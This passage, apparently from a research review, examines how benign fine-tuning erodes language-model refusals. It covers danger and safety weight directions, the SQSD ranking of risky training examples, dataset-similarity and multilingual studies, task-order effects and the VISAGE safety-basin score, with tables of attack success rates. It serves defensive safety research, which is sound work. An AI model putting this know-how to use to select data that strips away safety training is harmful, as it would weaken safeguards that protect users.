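The researchers fine-tuned each chat model on 3,000 unsafe examples, then subtracted the original weights from the final ones to get a danger direction, $V_{\text{danger}}$. They made two for each model, one from the Aegis dataset and one from BeaverTails. To get the safety direction, $V_{\text{safety}}$, they trained the original model to prefer safer answers, using direct preference optimization, and again subtracted the original weights.

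They checked the directions by moving the weights along them without further training. Safety fell steadily along both danger directions in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7b-Chat. It rose along the safety direction in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but Llama-2-7b-Chat was already so safe that the preference training had little left to improve.

With these directions the researchers could follow ordinary fine-tuning as it happened. If $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, the drift along a direction $V$ is

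$$p(t) = \left\langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\; \frac{V}{\lVert V\rVert} \right\rangle.$$

Safety scores came from a reward model, a model trained to rate answers, which here rated safer answers higher. While Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its average rating fell in two phases. At first the weights drifted quickly towards danger, from 0 to about 6, but the rating fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, and the rating dropped from 4 to below 1. Drift along the safety direction stayed near zero throughout.

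Drift towards danger rose in all six combinations of the three models with Alpaca and Dolly. Five of the six showed the two-phase decline, while Llama-3.1 on Alpaca lost safety more evenly. Drift also increased with the amount of data. Qwen3-8B ended at about 8 along the BeaverTails direction with a rating of 3.8 after training on 3,000 Alpaca examples, and at about 12 with a rating of −0.3 after training on 50,000.

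The drift is only limited evidence of a mechanism, because the danger directions come from supervised fine-tuning and the safety direction comes from preference training. Any supervised fine-tuning might change some of the same weights as the danger directions, such as those that control the style of a reply, and this would look like drift towards danger. Measuring drift towards a model fine-tuned on other harmless answers would show how much of the drift is related to safety.

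To score an example $z$, SQSD calculates the change $\Delta W_m(z)$ that one training step on it would make to each weight matrix $m$. With LoRA, where the matrix is $W + BA$ up to a constant, this is

$$\Delta W_m(z) \approx -\eta\,(B\,\nabla_A + \nabla_B\, A),$$

where $\nabla_A$ and $\nabla_B$ are the gradients for the two thin matrices. The score adds up how much better the change agrees with danger than with safety:

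$$\text{SQSD}(z) = \sum_m \Big[\cos\big(\Delta W_m(z), V_{\text{danger},m}\big) - \cos\big(\Delta W_m(z), V_{\text{safety},m}\big)\Big].$$

Computing cosines separately for each matrix gives every matrix the same weight in the total. Suppose a step makes a change of length 10 in one matrix, where the difference between the cosines is 0.1, and a change of length 1 in another, where the difference is −0.8. The example would look risky with raw inner products, which total 10 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2, but not with the cosines, which total 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7.

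SQSD starts these steps from points where safety was changing quickly, rather than from the original weights, because the two-phase decline suggests that the same small change can be harmless at one point and damaging at another. For the danger part of the score, it starts from a checkpoint in a pilot fine-tuning run where the safety rating fell steeply for each unit of drift. For the safety part, it starts from the original weights moved 20% to 50% of the way along $V_{\text{safety}}$.

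### A test on five groups

The researchers ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly with each method and took five groups of 1,000, spaced evenly from the top of the ranking to the bottom. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each group with LoRA for ten passes, then tested it on CategoricalHarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions, with Llama Guard as judge. As a baseline, they also ranked the examples with the reward model that had supplied the safety ratings. The table gives the ASR for Qwen3-8B and Dolly.

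| Ranking method | Top | Second | Middle | Fourth | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation matching | 9.6% | 16.4% | 52.2% | 27.6% | 25.6% |
| Gradient matching | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| Self-influence with length term | 48.4% | 34.7% | 7.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| LARF | 84.2% | 70.9% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% |
| Reward model | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| SQSD, Aegis direction | 45.3% | 28.4% | 15.5% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
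| SQSD, BeaverTails direction | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The group that gradient matching ranked most dangerous was the least damaging of the five, and the group it ranked in the middle was the most damaging. Both versions of SQSD ranked all five groups correctly.

The next table summarises the results across all models and datasets. Each method has six settings, except SQSD, which has 12 because it has two danger directions. The gap is the top group's ASR minus the bottom group's. The rank correlation, calculated here from the published results for each group, is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed order.

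| Ranking method | Settings in the right order | Average gap, points | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD | 10 of 12 | 49.9 | 0.98 |
| Reward model | 1 of 6 | 43.8 | 0.65 |
| LARF | 0 of 6 | 33.8 | 0.38 |
| Gradient matching | 1 of 6 | 6.7 | 0.12 |
| Self-influence with length term | 0 of 6 | 6.5 | −0.15 |
| Representation matching | 0 of 6 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

Counting only perfect orders penalises small mistakes as much as large ones. In the four settings with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1, LARF's only mistakes were swaps between neighbouring groups whose ASRs differed by at most 11 points. Cao and colleagues found that changing the random seed can move harmful compliance by that much. LARF's low average comes from Llama-2-7b-Chat, where its order was partly or almost entirely reversed. SQSD would also do better if small mistakes counted less, because one of its two failures consists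 of swaps between groups that differed by less than a point.

SQSD rankings worked for models other than the one that produced them. The following table shows the ASR when the researchers used one model or training method to score examples and another for fine-tuning.

| Scored with | Fine-tuned | Dataset | Top | Second | Middle | Fourth | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Alpaca | 42.6% | 27.3% | 6.6% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
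| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 79.6% | 71.1% | 33.6% | 28.4% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Dolly | 55.1% | 22.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Dolly | 28.9% | 9.8% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA | Qwen3-8B, all weights | Dolly | 10.7% | 7.8% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The order survived every transfer, apart from one tie. A developer could therefore score data with a small model before training a larger one.

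The researchers also removed parts of the score one at a time, using Qwen3-8B, Dolly and the BeaverTails direction. Removing normalisation had the largest effect, reducing the gap from 68.7 points to 12.5, and the middle group then did more damage than the top one. With only the danger direction, the gap was still 64.5 points, though two groups changed places. With only the safety direction, it was 20.9. The result for the danger direction contrasts with gradient matching, which failed when He and colleagues used only harmful anchors. A full training run on harmful answers has to overcome the model's refusals, so the danger direction may already include the move away from refusing. He and colleagues could capture that move only by adding safe anchors.

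### How far to trust the comparison

The researchers who invented SQSD also tested rival scores, and some of their versions differ from the originals. For gradient matching, they subtracted similarity to two sets of safe answers, each at full weight, whereas He and colleagues' formula subtracts one average. With two subtractions, the features that harmful and safe answers share no longer cancel, so an example equally similar to both would look safe instead of neutral. The SQSD researchers also seem to have computed gradients over the whole answer instead of only its first ten tokens. Their version of LARF uses plain inner products, although Li and colleagues specify cosines.

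These changes could explain some of the poor results, but not all of them, because Zhang and colleagues kept the ten-token cutoff and gradient matching still ranked damaging Dolly examples at the bottom. In each of the three papers, the authors' own method performed best overall. Zhang and colleagues and the SQSD researchers did not test each other's methods, so it is unclear whether DataShield would also order the middle groups correctly.

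The results also depend on the benchmark. When the researchers tested the same fine-tuned models on AdvBench, SQSD ranked the groups correctly in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the failures, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the middle Alpaca group produced an ASR of 76.0%, compared with 70.0% for the top group. The middle group's ASR on the main benchmark was only 18.7%. LARF got none of the six orders right on the main benchmark and two right on AdvBench.

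The reward model's good result is harder to dismiss. It rates only how safe an example's text looks and uses nothing from the model to be fine-tuned. Its average gap of 43.8 points nearly matches the 44.5 for SQSD with the Aegis direction, though SQSD reached 55.3 with the BeaverTails direction. Llama Guard did similarly well on the top-ranked Dolly examples in Zhang and colleagues' test.

One explanation is that the "benign" datasets contain some mildly harmful examples. DataShield's top-ranked Dolly examples include advice on faking a fever to stay home from school and a list of quick ways to lose all one's money. Such examples are far milder than the test prompts, but training on them still rewards going along with a dubious request. Examples like these may cause some of the damage that researchers attribute to hidden properties of gradients or activations. Removing everything that a content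 judge finds even slightly suspicious, then ranking the rest, would show how much the more elaborate scores add. So far, SQSD's clearest advantage is in the middle of the range, where the reward model often put groups in the wrong order.

### Is SQSD a forecast?

To use SQSD, a developer who has the original model and the data also has to train a harmful reference model and a safer one, run a pilot fine-tuning with regular safety tests to find a sensitive checkpoint, and compute a gradient for every example.

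The pilot run raises the most serious doubt. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers used the checkpoint at step 5,850. Ten passes over 5,000 examples in batches of 8 take 6,250 steps, so the pilot was almost finished. If the pilot uses the dataset the developer wants to assess, the score depends on a model that has already suffered most of the damage. The developer can still use the score to choose data for the next run, but it comes too late to prevent the damage from the first.

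The Alpaca results for Qwen3-8B and Llama-2-7b-Chat avoid this problem because the checkpoint came from a pilot on Dolly. Three of these four settings had the groups in the right order, and the fourth missed by less than a point. The ranking therefore seems to need a partly eroded model, but not one trained on the data being ranked. With a poorly chosen checkpoint on Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the gap shrank to 37.3 points, but the only ranking error was a swap between two groups less than a point apart.

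The researchers also chose checkpoints using the results that the scores were supposed to predict. They usually took the most sensitive checkpoint, but they report switching to a lower-ranked one when the scores did not consistently predict the damage. They list the third or fourth choice for three of the 12 settings, and all three are among the ten successes. Without those switches the total might have been seven, which would still be far better than chance. However, someone with a new dataset would not have the test results to guide the choice.

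Even a perfect ranking does not predict how much damage the examples will do. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its top Dolly group, the ASR was 71.3% at their usual learning rate and 13.9% at a fifth of that rate, although the five groups stayed in the same order.

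## Does similarity between whole datasets predict the damage?

A developer choosing between two datasets needs one number for each. Similarity is an obvious candidate, but researchers use the word for three comparisons. They may compare the task data with harmful data, as anchor-based selection does, or with the data that taught the model to refuse. They may also compare the task examples with one another to see how uniform the dataset is. These measures can disagree about the same dataset. For example, a thousand sonnets about the sea would be very uniform but unlike both harmful answers and refusals.

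*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* dismisses similarity and argues that the damage depends on the structure of the task, partly because He and colleagues were able to find damaging examples with gradients. But comparing activations also found damaging examples in Alpaca, so similarity carries some information about risk. The question is how much of that information remains when whole datasets are compared.

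### Examples that resemble one another

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by the activations each example produced in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fine-tuning the model on 100 random examples from a cluster of list questions raised its attack success rate on HEx-PHI from 0% to 56.3%. The 100 examples most similar to harmful answers raised it to only 40.7%. With Dolly, the rate was 68.7% after training on a cluster of similar examples and 52.3% after training on those most similar to harmful answers. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 75.0%.

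Their explanation is that a model trained on uniform data fits itself narrowly to that data and loses what it learned earlier. Gradients offer a more specific reason. If $n$ gradients of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine of $c$, the length of their mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)c}{n}}.$$

For a batch of 20 unrelated examples ($c = 0$) this is 0.22, and for a batch with $c = 0.5$ it is 0.72. Under plain gradient descent, the more uniform batch would move the weights more than three times as far. But uniformity only amplifies the direction the examples share, so a batch of near-identical refusals would strengthen refusal as efficiently as a uniform harmful batch would weaken it. Uniformity therefore can't predict damage without separate evidence that the shared direction is harmful.

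The Alpaca experiment also can't show that uniformity caused the damage. Hsiung and colleagues wanted to know whether lists are dangerous in themselves or whether any uniform group would do the same damage, but they tested a cluster of lists, which the rewriting experiment by He and colleagues had already linked to damage. Fine-tuning on each of the 20 clusters and comparing the damage from each with how similar its examples are would separate the two explanations. Xiao and colleagues' finding that varied styles do the least damage gives some independent support to the uniformity explanation.

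### Resemblance to the safety training

Developers rarely publish their safety-training data, so Hsiung and colleagues built their own safety-trained models. They trained the Llama-2-7B base model on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safety examples from a pool of 7,774 harmful prompts answered by Llama-2-7b-Chat. For each later task, they chose the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples whose activations were most similar to the task data, the same number of the least similar, and a random set. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on the task.

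The table shows the ASR after fine-tuning on Alpaca or on Samsum, the set of summarised conversations. In the columns marked "defended", the fine-tuning data also included safety examples equal to 3% of the task data.

| Safety examples in the original training | Alpaca | Alpaca, defended | Samsum | Samsum, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 31.7% | 55.7% | 17.7% |
| 1,000 most similar | 48.3% | 32.7% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
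| 1,000 random | 56.3% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 least similar | 45.3% | 29.0% | 47.7% | 3.7% |
| 5,000 most similar | 44.7% | 27.7% | 39.0% | 4.3% |
| 5,000 random | 41.3% | 23.0% | 36.7% | 3.3% |
| 5,000 least similar | 39.7% | 17.3% | 35.7% | 2.0% |
| All 7,774 | 32.3% | 21.7% | 29.7% | 2.7% |

The most similar safety data left the 7-billion-parameter models less safe than the least similar data did in 23 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons include a second defence and two more tasks (the list examples and 100 openly harmful ones).

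The size of the effect is less impressive. The paper highlights a reduction of up to 10.33 points, but in the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap on Alpaca is that large only with the added defence (27.7% against 17.3%). Without the defence, the gap is 5.0 points, equal to the median difference Cao and colleagues found between runs with different random seeds. Hsiung and colleagues do not report how much their results vary across seeds.

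A 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Samsum does show a 10.33-point gap without any defence (80.3% against 70.0%). However, the larger models trained on similar safety data were already less safe before fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, their average ASR before fine-tuning was 16.7%, compared with 10.3% for models trained on the least similar data. Some of the final gap may therefore reflect weaker initial safety training, rather than safety training that fine-tuning eroded more easily.

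The random sets don't always fall in the middle, either. With 1,000 safety examples and no defence, the random set gave the worst result on Alpaca, slightly worse than using no safety data. It was also the worst on Alpaca at both sizes with the 13-billion-parameter model.

Quantity mattered at least as much as similarity. Without a defence, the full pool beat every subset on both tasks in the table, even though it contains all the supposedly fragile examples, so adding similar safety examples to dissimilar ones seems to help. With a defence, however, the 5,000 least similar examples did slightly better than the full pool. Comparing subsets of that size is also a weak test of similarity, because any two sets of 5,000 drawn from 7,774 examples must share at least 2,226.

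The result may be compatible with two-sided gradient matching, even though that method gives an example a lower risk score when it resembles safe answers. Gradient matching subtracts whatever the harmful and safe anchors have in common, including their requests. Hsiung and colleagues subtract nothing, so a high similarity may mean only that the task's requests look like harmful ones. In that case, the later task would train the model to answer directly the kind of request that safety training had taught it to refuse. The linear models forgot most in this situation.

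An older experiment suggests the same. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained the Llama-2-7B base model on one of three safety tasks and then on a question-answering task. The safety tasks were answering multiple-choice questions that probe for social bias (BBQ), labeling statements as toxic or not (based on ToxiGen), and replying gracefully to an unsafe remark (SaFeRDialogues). The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost on each safety task.

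| Safety task | After science questions, four options | After common-sense questions, five options | After common-sense questions, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 43.5 | 46.9 | 13.5 |
| ToxiGen | 6.9 | 4.0 | 38.1 |
| SaFeRDialogues | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

Accuracy on BBQ fell most after training on the multiple-choice tasks, while accuracy on ToxiGen, which calls for a two-way judgement, fell most after the yes-or-no task. Accuracy on the free-text safety task fell little after any of them. The yes-or-no dataset was therefore the least harmful of the three after safety training on BBQ and the most harmful after safety training on ToxiGen. A later task appears to do more damage when it shares an answer format with the safety task. However, Ung and colleagues tested only nine pairs of tasks, and they measured accuracy on the safety tasks, not refusals.

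### A theory of overlapping data

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse fine-tuning in which the developer mixes in safety data. Training minimises the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the loss on the safety data. Since the original safety data may be secret, the developer uses a substitute. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the safety loss that shrinks as $\lambda$ grows and as the substitute's requests and answers get closer to the originals.

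A second bound concerns how much task performance the safety data can cost:

$$\text{task loss above its minimum} \;\le\; \lambda \sum_{x} q(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big).$$

The sum covers only requests $x$ that occur in both datasets. Here $q(x)$ is the share of the safety data made up of request $x$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the safety data's answers to it, $\hat\mu(x)$, differ from the task's answers, $\mu_f(x)$. If a tenth of the safety requests also occur in the task data, with a divergence of 2 between the answers, then $\lambda = 0.5$ gives an upper bound of 0.1. If the answers agree, the bound is zero however many requests overlap. The linear models behaved similarly.

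However, the theory doesn't explain why benign data erode safety. The bound on the safety loss contains a term proportional to $1/\lambda$, so it places no limit on the damage from ordinary fine-tuning, where $\lambda$ is zero. The analysis also assumes that the model can fit the answers to each request independently, but safety erodes because training on one request changes the answers to others. The second bound is zero if two datasets have no request in common, which may be true of Alpaca and a set of harmful requests. The theory would then predict that the two are perfectly compatible.

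Chen and colleagues' results fit the theory, but they measured loss rather than refusals. In place of safety data they used Orca, a general instruction dataset with answers by GPT-4. Training on a substitute for Orca preserved the model's performance on Orca better when the substitute's answers came from GPT-4 than when they came from an older model. When they kept Orca in the mix while teaching a new task, the model lost less of its potential improvement on code editing than on Alpaca, whose instructions are more like Orca's.

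Similarity between safety data and task data can also help. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, report that safety examples mixed into fine-tuning protect a model much better when they copy the task's format and prompting style. Timing probably explains why this differs from Hsiung and colleagues' result. When a model sees similar safety and task examples together, each training step must fit both, so the model has to learn what distinguishes them. Nothing prevents task training from overwriting what the model learned from safety examples if those examples came first.

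### Summary statistics of a dataset

Other researchers look for simpler properties that predict the damage. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six datasets: Alpaca, three small sets on engineering, law and cybersecurity, and two openly harmful sets. They then attacked the models with three methods that search for prompts that defeat refusals. The average attack success rate was 18.8% before fine-tuning, between 20.0% and 21.7% after the four benign sets, and 42.5% and 61.7% after the two harmful ones.

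Six of the 13 properties they measured had a statistically significant rank correlation with ASR, including answer length (0.71), answer toxicity (0.70) and the diversity of the answers' vocabulary (−0.71). The similarity they measured, between each prompt and its own answer, had almost no correlation with ASR (0.04).

These correlations are much weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. The p-values correspond to 18 data points (six datasets times three attacks), but each property has only six distinct values. With six datasets, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and none does. Much of the pattern also comes from the contrast between harmful and benign data, which a content filter would detect anyway. The rates move in steps of 1.25 percentage points, which implies 80 test prompts per attack, so the benign datasets differ by at most four answers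 out of 240.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to forecast how unsafe fine-tuning will make a model. They run every training example through the original model and average the activations at each layer. They then add this average, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, to the model's activations while it answers harmful test prompts. The forecast is the share of unsafe answers the model then gives. The table compares forecasts with results for Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe answers 40.75% of the time before fine-tuning.

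| Dataset | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Benign instructions, some about safety | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Benign instructions, none about safety | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The method correctly forecasts a rise for all four datasets and a larger rise for the more damaging dataset in each pair, including the surprising result that secure code does more damage than insecure code. But its forecasts are higher for both instruction sets than for either code set, and the instruction sets did less damage. The rank correlation across the four datasets is −0.6. For the instructions without safety topics, the forecast rise of 11 points is almost three times the actual rise of 4. Wang and colleagues also report the best result from a range of values for $\alpha$, and someone who hasn't yet fine-tuned the model wouldn't know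 which value to choose.

### The same examples in nine languages

Translation is an unusually clean test of whether a dataset's content determines its risk. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless examples in English with the help of a language model and translated them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models on each version and tested them on 440 harmful prompts. The table shows compliance with the English prompts for the smallest model in each family, averaged over three seeds.

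| Model | Before | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The Hindi data raised compliance with harmful requests by 47 points in one model and lowered it by 47 in Qwen. The drop in Qwen probably reflects general decline, since it also complied with fewer harmless requests after fine-tuning. Even without Qwen, the Hindi data did about three times as much damage to Gemma as to Llama. A score calculated from the text alone could not predict these differences between models.

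The answer also depends on the language of the test. After training on Hindi, the Llama model complied more often in English but less often in Hindi, where its rate fell from 23.0% to 13.7%. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model barely changed in English after training on English, but after training on Portuguese it complied with four times as many Portuguese prompts as before. The amount of online text in a language predicted the change in compliance in that language for the smallest Gemma and Llama models (rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84). The correlation was not significant for the other four models, or for any model tested in English.

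Fine-tuning can make a model less safe in a language that the fine-tuning data doesn't include. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. A safety classifier flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers before fine-tuning and 17.9% after, with no detectable change in English. When the researchers replaced the Korean examples with more English and Chinese ones, the Korean rate still rose to about 18%, so comparing the training and test languages would not have predicted the increase.

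Some of that rise comes from the classifier, which also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the model's Korean answers to harmless prompts. Three outside Korean speakers, blind to which model wrote each answer, all found an increase, but one about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's. Hawkins and colleagues translated answers back into English before an automatic judge labelled them, so their figures may have a similar problem.

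### Does a dataset have a fixed risk?

If each dataset had its own level of risk, it should do roughly the same damage whatever training came before it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on three tasks (completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions) in all six orders, with 5,000 examples per task. The table shows how much each task changed the HarmBench ASR, in points, at each position. The figures for the second and last positions are averages over two orders, calculated from the published rates.

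| Task | Llama: first | Llama: second | Llama: last | Mistral: first | Mistral: second | Mistral: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +24.6 | +6.7 | −8.3 | +7.1 | −2.5 | −11.9 |
| German summaries | +22.9 | +5.8 | +2.5 | +16.2 | +10.4 | −0.6 |
| Science questions | +4.6 | +7.1 | +17.3 | +13.3 | +11.7 | +6.0 |

For Llama, the ranking reverses completely. Training a fresh model on science questions raises its ASR only from 5.8% to 10.4%, but science questions do by far the most damage when they come last, leaving the ASR at 47.7% on average. Code does the most damage to a fresh model but lowers the ASR when it comes last. A developer who tested each dataset on the original model and put the safest one last would have chosen the most damaging final task.

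Chance is unlikely to explain this, because when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with three seeds, Llama's final ASR had a standard deviation of only 2.5 points. The explanation also can't be that damage levels off once a model has lost some safety, because the science questions did more damage when they came later. The earlier tasks may weaken refusals in a way that shows only after the science questions change the format of the model's answers, but nobody has tested this.

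All 12 sequences still ended with a higher ASR than the original model, so the order affects how much safety the model loses rather than whether it loses any. Three successive batches of code also raised Llama's ASR by 22.9 points, so safety can decline even when the type of data stays the same. *SafeAnchor* (2026) found a steadier decline when adapting Llama-2-7b-Chat to three subject areas in turn. The model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6, with each drop slightly larger than the one before.

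A dataset's risk also depends on the learning rate. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven specialised tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate did considerably more damage to safety on most tasks, but it also usually gave better task performance, so developers have a reason to choose it. Mistral, which complied with 65.5% of the harmful prompts before any fine-tuning, lost much of its remaining safety even at the lower rate.

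### What a test of similarity would need

The small-network experiments suggested that forgetting might peak at intermediate similarity, but none of these studies can confirm or rule that out for refusals. Hsiung and colleagues compared only three levels of similarity. Their random set has an intermediate average, but it mixes very similar examples with very dissimilar ones, so its poor result on Alpaca isn't evidence of a peak. Training a separate model on each of five or more similarity bands of the safety data would show whether the damage rises steadily or peaks in the middle.

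Their experiment also doesn't match the choice a developer faces. It keeps the task fixed and varies the safety training, whereas a developer has a finished model and several candidate datasets. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that companies offering fine-tuning could compare a customer's data with the safety data behind several models and pick the model whose safety data is least similar. Nobody has yet taken one model with known safety data, ranked a few dozen benign datasets by their similarity to that data, and checked whether the ranking predicts the damage. For published models, only the original developer has the safety data needed for this test.

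Such a test would have to measure requests and answers separately. Hsiung and colleagues take their activations from the last token of the answer, where the activation reflects both. If opposed outputs cause the damage, the most dangerous datasets should combine requests like those in the safety data with answers unlike refusals. A single similarity score can't distinguish these from datasets that resemble the safety data in both requests and answers. Because of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's reversal, researchers would also have to recalculate the similarity from the current model's activations after every round of fine-tuning, as the ranking for the original model may no longer apply.

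## How far can the weights move before refusals fail?

The same dataset can damage one model far more than another, so a forecast also has to account for the model. One way to test a model is to change its weights directly, without any training data, and measure how large a change breaks its refusals. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* by adding random noise to the weights. Refusals survived small amounts of noise and then collapsed abruptly. The researchers use the term "safety basin" for the region around the original weights where the model still refuses.

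### Moving the weights at random

In the one-dimensional version, the researchers draw a random direction $d$ in weight space and measure the attack success rate $S$ as they move the weights $\theta$ along it:

$$f(\alpha) = S(\theta + \alpha \hat d), \qquad \hat d_i = \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}\,\lVert\theta_i\rVert.$$

The second formula rescales the direction in each layer $i$, so that a step of $\alpha = 0.1$ changes every layer by a tenth of that layer's own length. The idea comes from *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017). In some networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. Without the rescaling, noise of a fixed size would make one of these two equivalent networks look much more fragile than the other.

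The two-dimensional version adds a second random direction and plots ASR over a plane. With billions of weights, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles. Peng and colleagues also plot planes through three models, such as a chat model and two fine-tuned versions of it. The two directions that define such a plane can overlap, so the researchers subtract from the second its component along the first, as gradient surgery does with conflicting gradients.

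The experiments moved $\alpha$ from −0.5 to 0.5 in Llama-2-7b-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. A keyword judge scored the answers to 80 AdvBench prompts. In all four models, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed flat in a basin around the original weights, then rose almost in a single step. A different judge and a different set of prompts gave the same shape, and the basin was wider in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 than in the 7-billion one. Capabilities changed more gradually, and Llama-2's algebra score was highest at $\alpha = 0.2$, some way from the original weights.

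Some perturbed models were still competent. At $\alpha = -0.25$, Llama-2 solved a budgeting problem correctly and began a computer virus tutorial that the original model had refused to write. At $+0.25$ it still refused, and at both ends of the range it produced gibberish. Because a keyword judge counts gibberish as a successful attack, the outermost points of the plot partly reflect a general breakdown of the model.

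How steep the basin's sides look also depends on the metric. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found sharp edges when they scored each answer as right or wrong, but a smooth curve when they used likelihoods. A model's tendency to refuse may therefore weaken well before its attack success rate rises, which would fit the two-phase decline seen during fine-tuning.

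### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues summarise the basin in a score called VISAGE. With ASR on a scale from 0 to 100, the one-dimensional score is

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[100 - S(\alpha)\big], \quad \text{over points where } S(\alpha) < 100.$$

Suppose the ASR at seven evenly spaced points is 100, 60, 0, 0, 0, 40 and 100. The condition drops the two points at 100. The others have safety margins of 40, 100, 100, 100 and 60, so the score is 80. As written, the formula measures the average depth of the basin and largely ignores its width. A basin with vertical sides would score 100 whether wide or narrow. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately in later work.

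The score is an average over three random directions, which takes roughly 4,800 answers per model. Llama-3 scored 90.4, Llama-2 85.3, Mistral 82.0 and Vicuna 77.4, although the original models all had attack success rates of 2.5% or less on AdvBench. The score therefore distinguishes between models that look about equally safe before fine-tuning.

To see whether it also predicts vulnerability, they fine-tuned two of the models on openly harmful examples. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on all 520 AdvBench prompts.

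| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score stayed slightly safer, but a score with no predictive value would rank two models correctly half the time. The gaps are at most 4 points, and Vicuna's score varies by about as much within the paper, from 73.3 in this comparison to 77.4 elsewhere. There was no test with benign data.

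Other experiments had the opposite result. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to classify news, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. Llama-3, which has the higher VISAGE score, then gave unsafe answers to 73.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 17.6% for Llama-2. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 100 random Alpaca examples left Llama-3 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 with about twice the ASR of the smaller Llama-2, even though the smaller Llama-2 has a narrower basin than the larger one. The recipes and system prompts may have differed, but so far there is no convincing evidence that VISAGE predicts how well a model's safety will survive fine-tuning.

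*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses VISAGE to compare models after fine-tuning. A Qwen2.5 model scored 21.1 after ordinary LoRA training and 28.8 with a defence called Vaccine. Here the score describes how robust the remaining safety is, rather than predicting what fine-tuning will do.

### The effect of the system prompt

The same weights can have very different scores under different system prompts.

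| Model | Default prompt | No prompt | Llama-2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 85.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | 81.1 | 90.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 74.1 | 20.8 | 85.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 82.0 | 56.1 | 80.2 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 |

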